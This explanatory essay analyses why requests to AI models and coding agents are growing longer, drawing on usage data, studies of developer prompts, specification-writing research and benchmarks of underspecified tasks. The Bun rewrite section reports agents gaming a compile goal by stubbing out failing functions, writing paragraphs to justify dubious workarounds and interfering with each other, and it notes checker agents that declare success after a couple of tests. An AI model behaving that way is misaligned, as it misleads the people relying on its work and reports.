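When a team keeps its conventions in an instruction file, its developers don't have to type them into every request. The user's message can therefore get shorter while the model's input gets longer, and two large measurements suggest both are happening.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 300 models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average input per request rose from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 input tokens.

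The company elvex, which sells businesses a platform for building and running AI agents, analyzed 3.8 million messages sent on it. According to elvex's *Context Engineering Is Replacing Prompt Engineering*, the median message shortened from about 164 characters to about 127, or a little over 20 words, while the average number of requests to a language model rose from about five per conversation to more than eight.

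| | OpenRouter | elvex |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One request to a model, with everything in it | One message from a user |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Earlier length | About 1,500 tokens | About 164 characters (roughly 41 tokens) |
| Later length | Over 6,000 tokens | About 127 characters (roughly 32 tokens) |
| Period | Early 2024 to late 2025 | The rollout of two new sets of features |

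The conversions assume four characters per token.

### What the two figures count

OpenRouter logs a request every time software calls a model. An agent calls the model at each step and resends the history, so one message from a user can produce dozens of requests, each longer than the last.

Aubakirova and colleagues had metadata for these requests, such as times and token counts, but not the text. Their figure therefore combines the user's words with system prompts, tool definitions, code, earlier replies and tool output. They interpret the growth as people supplying more material, such as documents and code, but the counts would be the same if a harness had added it.

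Longer runs alone would also raise the average. Suppose a harness starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each step adds 400 tokens of history. The average request would contain 19,800 tokens over a 60-step run and 31,800 over a 120-step run, even if the user typed the same sentence both times.

AI agents can take hundreds of steps on a single task. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, tests models on tasks from real sessions and publishes the average number of steps they take. In its CursorBench 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon took 41 steps per task at medium effort and 73 at extra high effort, while Fable 5.2 took 295 at its maximum setting. The requests that start such runs can be very short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one of Cursor's test tasks, which consists of a pasted error trace and the word "fix".

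The two trends are compatible. The elvex figure covers only the messages that users send, and the drop of 37 characters is about nine tokens, less than 0.2% of a 6,000-token request. OpenRouter's data could contain the same drop without anyone noticing. In the coding agents that Paixão and colleagues studied, the user's test sentence made up less than 0.1% of each latest request.

### Why messages on elvex got shorter

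The company attributes the rise in the number of requests per conversation to two sets of features. The first, which it calls context engineering, adds company documents, earlier workflows and output formats to a user's message before the model receives it. The second, agentic planning, splits a large task into smaller ones. The company says these features led people to stop explaining what the platform already had and to take on more complex work.

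The rise in requests is weak evidence that work is becoming more complex. Splitting the same task into parts or sending more messages in each conversation also produces more requests.

The company also measured these changes while it was introducing the features it sells, so better models, new customers or growing experience could have contributed. *Context Engineering vs Prompt Engineering* (Cravero, 2026), a post by elvex's head of demand generation, gives slightly different figures: a fall from 160 characters to 125, and a rise from five requests to 8.5. The two accounts differ more on satisfaction, with the share of positive ratings starting at roughly 60% in one and 50% in the other, and ending at nearly 80% in both.

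Sachin Kamdar, elvex's chief executive, acknowledges in IT Brew's *Tech stack changing as prompt requests shorten* that the data are internal and that the customers are mostly larger companies, but he suspects the pattern holds elsewhere. The figures are reasonable evidence that messages got shorter on one workplace platform, but much weaker evidence of why.

### How much of OpenRouter's rise comes from programming

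The average request can grow because long types of request become more common, even if no type gets longer. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year.

Suppose that programming requests always average 20,000 tokens and all others 1,500. Dividing each group's tokens by its average length gives its number of requests, so if programming has a share *s* of all tokens, the overall average is

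*mean = 1 / (s/20,000 + (1 − s)/1,500)*

The average is about 1,670 tokens at 11% and about 2,790 at 50%. The change in mix raises the average by about two-thirds, while OpenRouter recorded a fourfold rise.

The fourfold rise began in early 2024, but the figures for programming cover only 2025. This makes little difference to the result. Even with no programming in early 2024, the average would have started at 1,500 and risen by 86%.

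Longer programming requests can't close the gap either. If half of all tokens come from other requests, and those average 1,500 tokens, the overall average can't exceed 3,000, however long the programming requests are. For the overall average to reach 6,000, programming would have to account for at least three-quarters of all tokens, or the other requests would have to average at least 3,000. Aubakirova and colleagues found that requests in other categories stayed relatively flat in length, but their category data begins in spring 2025, and those requests may have grown longer before then.

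It is unclear what the 50% measures, because the study's text describes it as a share of tokens and the chart's caption describes it as a share of queries. If half of all requests had been about programming and averaged 20,000 tokens, the overall average would have been above 10,000, so a share of tokens fits the reported average of 6,000 much better.

In that case, programming was still a small minority of requests, as in the example above, where it supplies half of the tokens but only 7% of the requests. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an agent's loop, but a rising mean doesn't show this, because a few very long requests can raise the mean on their own.

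The categories are also rough. OpenRouter assigned them automatically to about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters. An agent's request often begins with the maker's system prompt, so the label may sometimes describe the product rather than what the user wanted.

Datadog found growth in a different set of customers, the companies that use its monitoring software. It calculated each company's average number of tokens per request. In a year, that average more than doubled for the median company and quadrupled for companies at the 90th percentile. A few very large customers couldn't have caused the change in the median, but the companies in the sample may have changed, and individual companies may have shifted toward longer kinds of request.

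### What people type to coding agents

Neither OpenRouter nor Datadog separates the words people type from the rest of the input. For coding agents, the best public source is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. By September 2026 it held more than 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls, or nearly nine calls per prompt.

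The most common identifiable request was to explain existing code, at 18% of prompts. Using version control accounted for 13%, and writing new code and debugging for 12% each. Almost a third of prompts fitted none of the categories. Many messages in a session are therefore routine follow-ups that need little explanation, so a low average length across all messages doesn't mean people describe new tasks briefly.

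In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) looked only at the first message of each session in an earlier version of the same collection. They found 1,589 requests to write new code or fix a fault, but more than half were not the user's own writing. In 523 cases the text was a plan that Claude Code had produced, and in 221 a program called Conductor had wrapped its own text around the prompt. After removing these and some smaller groups, the researchers had 718 messages.

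A study that treats every message with the user role as typed by a person would therefore be wrong about most of this sample. It could also report that people were writing longer prompts when the increase came from agents writing longer plans. The 229,000 prompts counted in *SWE-chat* may include many messages that no person typed.

The 718 messages that people wrote averaged 1,427 characters, or about 350 tokens. That is 11 times elvex's median, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a mean of opening messages about code and the second is a median of all messages at work.

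Most of the 718 were informal and contained few kinds of information:

| Content of the opening message | Share |
|---|---|
| The problem or requested feature, and nothing else | 64% |
| The same, plus only minor extras such as a link or a date | 24% |
| What should happen instead (bug reports only) | 5% |
| Why the user wants the feature (feature requests only) | 9% |

A long message can still belong in the first row, because Kim and colleagues recorded which kinds of information a message contained, not how much of each. A long pasted error log, for example, could count simply as a statement of the problem. The agent gets facts from such a message but has to work out the goal itself. The goal is obvious for many bugs, such as crashes, but less obvious when a program does something reasonable that the user doesn't want.

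Users often supply the missing information later. In *SWE-chat*'s Claude Code sessions, people corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, while the agent asked a question in about 3% of turns. The 46% is approximate because a language model labelled these reactions, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was a complaint in 79 of 100 test cases. Sessions had around 13 prompts each, so the opening message may be a small part of what a user tells the agent.

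Baumann and colleagues also found that people typed more per line of finished code when the agent wrote practically all of it than when they shared the coding. The comparison doesn't control for the difficulty of the work, but it doesn't support the idea that people type less when they hand over more of the coding. Sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

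Developers who publish their logs are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced are missing, so the collection probably underestimates how often short requests fail.

### What developers ask for

In March 2026, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026). The developers wrote 380 prompts in sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes, averaging at least one every four minutes. The researchers classified each prompt by what it referred to, the context it supplied, the limits it set and how it steered the agent.

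Four developers passed an average of 104.5 of the 136 tests and could explain their work well. They described how the interface should look or behave in 42% of their prompts. Another four passed 43.5 tests on average and explained their work less well. They specified the implementation more often, setting out data values, state or rules in 30% of their prompts and referring to specific code in 8%.

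With ten people, this is only suggestive. The agent's failures may have led developers to specify the implementation, rather than the other way around. All ten also had a document describing the required behaviour, so they didn't have to work out the goals themselves. Still, prompts that were more specific about code were not associated with better results, and the more successful group mostly described the outcome they wanted.

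One of the remaining two developers passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding. This developer asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts and admitted they hadn't really looked at any files.

### Whether cheap context explains the growth

If prompts are growing because software can now assemble context easily, people should be typing about as much as before while the rest of the input grows. The elvex figures fit this prediction, as does the growth in total input that OpenRouter and Datadog measured. For coding agents, the evidence on typed messages covers only 2026, so it can't show whether people type more or less than they used to.

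*Codified Context* (2026) covers 283 sessions over 70 days on one software project, in which agents took 16,522 turns on their own in response to 2,801 human prompts. The project had prepared extensive documentation for its agents, and over 80% of the prompts were 100 words or fewer. The paper presents the short prompts as consistent with the idea that prepared context reduces the need to explain. But it doesn't compare these sessions with ones that lacked the documentation, and developers in the *RealSWE* sample often leave out explanations anyway.

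According to Datadog, the context windows of leading models grew in two years from 128,000 tokens to as many as two million. But the older window could already hold about 20 requests of the average length OpenRouter later reported, just over 6,000 tokens, so lack of space had not kept the average request short. Datadog also found that most teams use far less than the full window. Larger windows matter mainly for long agent runs, where the history would otherwise need summarizing sooner.

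Another factor is the price of resending the same text. Prompt caching lowers it by reusing earlier computation on repeated text, and most major providers now support it, according to a Datadog guide for developers. Caching can also discourage trimming during a session, because a change near the start prevents reuse of everything after it.

Many teams don't benefit from the discount for repeated text, however. In March 2026, only 28% of the calls in Datadog's data to models that support caching used any cached text. Datadog suggests that the usual cause is the layout of the prompt, for example when an application puts changing information ahead of its fixed instructions. Calls that use the cache may be longer than average, so they could account for much more than 28% of the text. But if most calls were billed at full price while the typical company's requests doubled in length, the discount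 probably wasn't the main reason for the growth.

The evidence is stronger that human effort has fallen. Language models wrote 542 of the 1,589 opening messages, about a third, in Kim and colleagues' initial sample. In *SWE-chat* as a whole, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions, and no person has to type those requests. People can now give an agent detailed instructions by approving a plan that an agent wrote.

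Some users evidently read the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. In *SWE-chat*, 14.7% of user interruptions came right after the action that ends planning, although that action makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent after it has finished a plan and before it edits any code.

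## Written specifications for long tasks

Redirecting an agent is easy when it has only finished a plan, because there is no work to throw away yet. Every hour the agent then works adds to what the user would have to discard.

If an agent answers in two minutes, a user can send one sentence, look at the result and send a correction. If each attempt takes ten hours, three attempts take more than a day, and the agent may have misread the request at the start and built everything else on the mistake. Petridis, Liu and colleagues argue in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) that people who delegate such work have to foresee ambiguities, errors and unusual cases that, in a quick exchange, they could correct as they appeared. One person they interviewed compared it to steering a Mars rover, where a wrong command takes 18 minutes to arrive.

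Larger tasks also contain more choices. Suppose a request leaves open 20 choices the user cares about, and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. If the guesses are independent, it gets all 20 right in about 36% of attempts (0.95^20). A better model that guesses correctly 99% of the time gets all 20 right in 82% of attempts, but on a job with 100 such choices it gets them all right in only 37%. Better models could therefore lead to longer prompts, because people give them bigger jobs. The real figures would be less extreme because guesses aren't independent, and an agent that understands the purpose of a job will get many of them right together.

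### Specifications for an AI and for a colleague

Petridis and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 16 people from their own institution: seven software engineers, six researchers, and three user-interface designers or engineers. All had used long-running AI tools extensively. Each chose a complex project that would take a few months, such as a literature review or planning a home renovation, and imagined giving it to a new team member.

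The participants spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, and the researchers varied which came first. The researchers described the AI as competent, based on the latest models of the time (they list Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5), and able to run code, search the internet and write documents. They then interviewed the participants, but nobody carried out any of the projects.

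The specifications averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for a colleague, though lengths varied widely. Both usually covered the reason for the project, its goals and its milestones. For a colleague, participants suggested possible directions, asked questions and tried to make the project appealing. Petridis and colleagues liken this to handing over a compass, and the more prescriptive specifications for the AI to laying "railway tracks". All 16 participants told the AI in detail what to produce. One, for example, asked it to score the novelty of a research idea from 0 to 100. Half listed sources the AI should use, and about half set conditions under which it had to stop and report.

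In the interviews, participants explained these differences by what they believed about each reader.

| Belief about the AI | Belief about a colleague | What participants added for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the letter of an instruction | Works out what the writer meant | Steps, templates and criteria |
| It carries on when it should stop and ask | Manages their own progress if motivated | Compulsory check-ins |
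| It knows a great deal, but may misapply it | Was hired for the relevant expertise | Chosen sources and background |
| It can read any amount | Has little time to read | Large collections of material |

The first two beliefs are about judgement, and a better model could make the steps and check-ins unnecessary. The last belief doesn't depend on judgement, because a participant who would happily give an AI 5,000 files would not give them all to a person, whose attention is more limited. Specifications for an AI might therefore stay longer than those for colleagues even if both had equally good judgement. Participants may have been especially generous with material because, as Petridis and colleagues point out, their employer paid for the computing.

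The study also suggests that a long task doesn't by itself require a long document. The colleague's project would also take months, yet the colleague received half as many words as the AI. Participants expected to keep talking with a colleague, and one wrote only that they should check in at their next meeting in two weeks. But participants expected the AI to rush ahead unless they used the document to stop it.

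The study records what 16 experienced users believed about models that are now more than a year old, and those models may have needed something different. Technical people are also used to writing specifications, while others who distrust an AI might not delegate to it at all. Petridis and colleagues expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as models get better at inferring intent, but they expect people will still need to communicate goals. They also suggest that people may move from tracks (detailed instructions) to a compass (goals) as they come to trust an AI, much as managers do with new staff. Clinical protocols and safety-critical engineering would be exceptions, because they need exact instructions whoever does the work.

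Most participants did not think the tracks were ideal. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, and wished the AI would first ask what the user really wanted.

### When the software grows and the prompt does not

A UW PLSE post reaches a similar conclusion by considering the finished product, in a thought experiment where the software gets longer but the prompt does not. It divides the details left to the agent into those the user doesn't care about, those the user was too lazy to write down, and those the user had not yet realised they cared about. It argues that the last two should not count against the model.

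One objection is that most of what people leave out is conventional or unimportant. Nobody needs to tell a competent programmer to hide a password as the user types it, and few users care which of two equivalent constructions a function uses. The post replies that anyone who believes this must accept all the consequences, and should never criticise a model for a bad interface they did not describe.

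That answer goes too far. People can leave a choice to someone's judgement and still care about the result. A restaurant customer who lets the cook choose the fish can still complain if it is spoiled. Reviewers can likewise reasonably mark down an ugly satellite application for poor taste, even though they can't say that the model violated their instructions.

The thought experiment does show that somebody makes each of these choices, but it doesn't follow that the user should write them all down. A detail is worth writing if the user cares about it, the agent would probably choose differently, and the agent can't find it out for itself. In the invented company with the login fault, the hospital contract meets all three conditions and the hidden password meets only the first. A second online shop may need as much code as the first but involve very few such decisions, so the necessary part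 of a specification grows with the number of unusual choices, not the number of lines of code.

The author's own prompts are less controlling than the argument might suggest. The post reproduces a dictated prompt of more than 600 words about a program that finds subtitles in videos. The author wants the program to recognise lines that appear one letter at a time. The author explains how this affects the first and last steps of the program's analysis, admits not remembering the steps in between, and asks the agent to work those out in the same way. The prompt is long mainly because it works through the first and last steps as examples.

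### Letting the agent draft the specification

The subtitle prompt is a request for an engineering guide, not code. In the workflow the post describes, the agent studies the existing program and writes a guide, usually more than 500 lines long. The author corrects the guide until it matches what they want, and only then has an agent write the code, which usually needs few or no changes. When something goes badly wrong, the author generally finds that the guide was incomplete.

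In *How to write a good spec for AI agents*, Osmani (2026) recommends a much shorter start, in which the user states a goal and a few core requirements and the agent expands them into a specification. Claude Code has a plan mode for this, which lets the agent read the code but not change it. The user asks the agent to point out anything ambiguous, corrects its mistakes, and saves the result in a file that later sessions can read. Osmani advises focusing first on what the software should do and why. The file should also list what the agent must always do, must ask about first, and must never do.

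GitHub's Spec Kit turns this into a fixed sequence. Suppose that the company with two login systems wants to retire the old one when the hospital contract ends. By Osmani's description of the tool, the work would go through four phases:

1. **Specify.** An employee explains who uses the old system and why it is closing. The agent writes a detailed account of what those customers should experience.
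2. **Plan.** The employee adds technical constraints, such as the billing software that shares the password store. The agent writes a technical plan.
3. **Tasks.** The agent divides the plan into small pieces that someone can test separately.
4. **Implement.** The agent completes the pieces, and the employee reviews each change.

The employee checks the result of each phase before the next begins. Petridis and colleagues cite the documentation of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, as one example of the same shift to specifications several pages long.

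In all these methods, the person writes a few paragraphs and the agent expands them into a longer document. That suits people who don't yet know what they want, because it is easier to recognise a mistake in a draft than to think of every requirement in advance. For the same reason, Petridis and colleagues propose that agents show rough drafts or first run a miniature version of the whole job, though they have not tested either idea.

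An agent's draft can also contain decisions that the user never made. Suppose the agent writes, on line 310 of its guide, that every customer must choose a new password when the old system closes. If the employee approves the guide without noticing that line, later sessions will treat the agent's guess as the company's instruction. The length of an approved specification is therefore a poor measure of how much the user has decided, particularly when careful reading takes longer than the user is willing to spend.

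A specification can also be too large for the agent. Osmani warns that models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions rises, and suggests giving the agent only the section it needs, with a short summary of the rest.

Not everyone is moving toward more specification. In Willison's interview with the Claude Code team, Cat Wu recalled that two years ago a product manager might have spent six months getting agreement on a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. Now a team can go from idea to product in as little as a week, and Wu thinks deciding what is worth building matters more than it did. Wu made an exception for infrastructure, where the details still have to be right. A detailed specification is useful mainly when a wrong version would be slow, expensive or dangerous to replace, which is true of fewer projects as agents get faster.

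### Agents that brief other agents

Agents also write specifications for each other. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that in most of its sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting". Agents in the *SWE-chat* logs often used subagents, which is roughly consistent with his claim.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that short instructions led AI agents to duplicate each other's work. In this system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search at the same time in separate context windows and report back. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective,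 an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task.

A more intelligent subagent would not have solved this on its own, because it could not tell from the phrase "research the semiconductor shortage" which part of the subject another agent had taken. The lead agent has to tell it.

Other instructions in the system made up for the model's weak judgement. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added numerical rules to the prompt: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic removed similar numbers from the chat prompt when it revised it for Fable 5.1 in 2026. Rules about how hard to work may well become unnecessary as models improve, but a subagent will still need to be told where its task ends.

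Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide, warns that every handoff between agents loses information. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company recommends dividing a job according to the information each agent needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the context that explains the code. Dividing the work less can reduce the amount of explanation needed more than writing better briefs does.

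The guide recommends using a separate agent to check finished work, since a checker needs little background. But that agent may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. Anthropic therefore recommends more specific instructions, such as telling the agent to run the full test suite and report every failure rather than telling it to make sure "it works".

### The Bun rewrite

The conversion of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust is a striking counterexample to the use of long written specifications. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Claude Code depends on it. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reports that Anthropic's team gave the model a single line of instruction and had a working version 11 days later. It quotes Cherny as saying "It was one prompt", though it also mentions steering along the way.

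Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and led the rewrite, gives a different account. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this is also the company's own account. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes the approach of telling Claude to rewrite Bun without mistakes and hoping for the best, but says this "is not what I did".

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide called PORTING.md. Doolpa's *Bun Begins AI-Assisted Port from Zig to Rust* (2026) gives the guide's length as 576 lines. A second file, LIFETIMES.tsv, recorded how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory, which Rust, unlike Zig, requires programmers to state. Agents proposed the entries, other agents looked for faults in them, and Sumner read the result.

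The next step was a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files, similar to the miniature run that Petridis and colleagues propose. For the full job, Sumner used about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He spent most of that time watching their output and correcting the instructions. The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

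Retellings also differ on simpler facts. Fortune gives the time as six days and the model as Opus 4.8, while The AI Corner names Opus 5 and 100,000 lines of Zig. Sumner reports 11 days, 535,496 lines, and an early version of Fable 5 for much of the work. Cherny may have been thinking of a single workflow, which can start from one message. Sumner's approximate version of the message that started the work on LIFETIMES.tsv is about 80 words long. Most of it is procedure: read every file, propose an entry, have two agents review it, apply their comments and save the result.

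Even so, 576 lines is only about one line of guidance for every 930 lines of Zig. The guide could be short because other material had already settled most of the decisions.

| Decision | What settled it |
|---|---|
| What each part of the program should do | The existing Zig code |
| Whether the new version behaves correctly | An existing test suite with over a million checks |
| How to express Zig code in Rust | PORTING.md |
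| How long to keep data in memory | LIFETIMES.tsv |
| Which commands an agent may run | A rule added after agents interfered with each other's work |
| What counts as fixing an error | A rule added after agents took shortcuts |

Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that "a codebase is a spec", and perhaps the only copy, because nobody knows every branch of a large program. Bun's original code served as a spec when it was ported from Zig to Rust. According to ice-ice-bear's *Bun Is Being Ported From Zig to Rust* (2026), the guide's first phase asked for a draft of each file that reproduced the original's logic, even if the draft would not yet compile (turn into a program the computer can run). Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both versions, and Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite.

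The last two rows of the table show what the agents did when nothing had settled how they should act. When told to get all the parts of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which met the request as worded but defeated its purpose. They also wrote long comments to justify doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

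The old code and tests were not a complete specification either. The new version passed the whole test suite before Sumner merged it, yet it introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently none of the tests did. Most of the other faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

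The Bun rewrite therefore qualifies the idea that larger tasks need longer prompts because they leave more to decide. It was enormous but left few decisions about behaviour open, since the goal was to change as little as possible. Cherny's other example is similar, and it shows that a short instruction can start weeks of work when the agent can look up the right answer in an existing product. According to The AI Corner, Cherny asked Claude to rewrite its desktop application in another language, run the old and new versions side by side, and compare them pixel by pixel until it was done. Claude was still working 15 days later.

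Someone who wants a product that doesn't exist yet can't point the agent to an existing example. In this case, it is more plausible that prompts are growing longer because tasks are getting larger, but the evidence is still limited. Petridis and colleagues asked only about projects lasting months, so their results can't show how much more people write as a task grows. To find out, researchers would have to compare requests for small and large jobs and record how much the agent could learn from existing code, tests and documents.

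## Experiments on how much instruction weaker and stronger models need

Collections of real requests show how much instruction people write. To find out how much of it a model needs, researchers hold a task fixed and change the instructions, the model, or both.

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested different prompts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to meet a series of requests by calling the right tools with the right arguments. To separate the effect of length from that of content, they included a prompt that was the default text pasted in twice.

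| System prompt | Average length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, pasted twice | 452 | 23.6 |
| Two instructions added | 302 | 36.0 |
| Four instructions added | 448 | 37.5 |

Each score comes from one run, and scores on this test can vary by about three points by chance. Repeating the prompt therefore made no detectable difference. Adding two instructions raised the score by 13 points and used a third fewer tokens than repeating the prompt. The other two instructions may have added nothing. Averaged over three runs, the score rose from 22.7 with the default prompt to 37.2 with all four instructions. Training the model further, with rewards for correct tool calls, raised it only to 39.4.

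Most of the added text consists of procedural instructions to stop and summarize once a tool call has met the request, check a tool's description before using it, break complex requests into steps, and read error messages before trying again. The longer prompt also specifies a different tool-call format from the default, which may account for part of the gain. Liu and colleagues saw a similar improvement with Qwen3-8B but did not try the new prompt on a much stronger model.

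Repeating text can sometimes help. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points across three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models had to find requirements scattered through a long conversation, a problem that hardly arises in a 228-token prompt.

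### What models guess when the prompt is silent

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied underspecification, where a prompt leaves out something that matters to its author. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten. The researchers then checked whether the answers met all 20.

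A requirement counted as guessed if a model met it at least 98% of the time without being told. This happened in 41.1% of cases across Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The rate was 44.7% for o3-mini, a reasoning model, and about 37% for Llama, so the more capable model needed somewhat less instruction.

The kind of requirement mattered much more than the model. Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% of those that apply only in particular situations, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that companies train models to follow the most common preferences, while special cases are hard to predict.

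Developers seem to be poor judges of which lines a model needs. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from existing developers' prompts, models met 65.2% of them anyway. But deleting such lines is risky, because the next version of the model may need them. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim.

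Stating all the requirements in one prompt also makes models less likely to follow them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 stated together, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for many that had no obvious conflict.

Yang and colleagues then used a program to search for the requirements worth including in Llama's prompts. It cut the prompts by 41% to 45%, dropping 77% of the format requirements, and raised compliance by an average of 3.8 points. A second program reworded and regrouped the requirements instead. It shortened the prompts less but raised compliance by 5.8 points.

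On a fourth task, building websites, the best prompt was longer than the original. The first program cut a 431-token prompt to 121 tokens and raised compliance from 44.1% to 47.4%. The second expanded it to 654 tokens and reached 53.5%.

### Taking requirements out of agents' tasks

Most of the tasks in *What Prompts Don't Say* require a single piece of text. An agent can gather information before it acts, so it might be able to find what a request leaves out.

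*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a collection of real coding problems, gives agents a problem statement, a list of requirements and, for many problems, an interface that specifies the names and argument formats the new code must use. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of problems with all of this information and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

Both models succeeded about two-thirds less often, but the drop overstates how much worse their work became. The tests check for particular names and behaviour, so a sound solution that uses different ones can fail. In a real project, a wrong name matters if other software depends on it, but otherwise it may not.

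In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of removing different kinds of information from tasks. They took tasks from MCP-Atlas, a collection in which agents use outside tools, and deleted one or two passages from each. The passages gave goals, constraints or one of two kinds of fact: inputs (such as which database to use) and context (such as who "the team" is). The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

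| Model | Full request | No goal | No constraint | No input | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 40.8 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 49.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 34.7 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 42.3 | 32.7 | 38.8 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 75.0 |

Pu and colleagues chose half of the altered tasks because agents had failed them in every trial, which partly explains the steep drops. Judging from the scores, only about a dozen tasks seem to have lacked context, so the high figures in the last column are uncertain.

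All five models solved between 42% and 47% as many tasks with the altered requests as with the full ones, and the stronger models didn't retain a larger share than the weaker ones. This fits the argument that intelligence can't replace missing information, but the models were fairly close in ability, so a wider range might show a difference.

Agents' success rates fell less when they could look for the missing information. Pu and colleagues also deleted passages from *SWE-Bench Pro* tasks, where the agent has the project's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the altered tasks, compared with 96% of the originals. The drop was smaller partly because only 31 of the 100 altered tasks were ones that agents had always failed.

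Vague wording can be worse than leaving information out. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, phrases such as "the file" often led the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the passage sometimes made it easier to see that something was missing.

### Agents that can ask

An agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, so a short request need not lead to a wrong result. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 100 software projects based on jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to build software that passed every test, without further help. The study ran two models under three conditions.

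| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column would be low for any model, because the tests depend on details such as how to start the program and what it should output. The gap between the other two columns is better evidence of the value of a written specification. Asking recovered 62% of what Luna lost through missing information and 52% of what GLM lost.

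Li and colleagues also tested seven other models after letting them ask a round of questions. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. On these projects, full requirements helped Luna more than switching to GPT-6 Astra did. They raised Luna's score by 26 points, while GPT-6 Astra scored 18 points higher than Luna when both had to ask questions. Li and colleagues didn't give GPT-6 Astra the full requirements, so it is unclear how much it would gain from them. GPT-6 Astra also helped to write the tasks and tests, which may have given it an advantage.

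Even after the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents gave wrong answers about it 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the difficulty was therefore in working out what to ask or in writing the code, but an agent can also misunderstand a clear reply.

The instructions in *SWE-Clar* told agents to clarify critical details. Agents ask much less when nobody tells them to. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that use websites and programs for different simulated users. When the user wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

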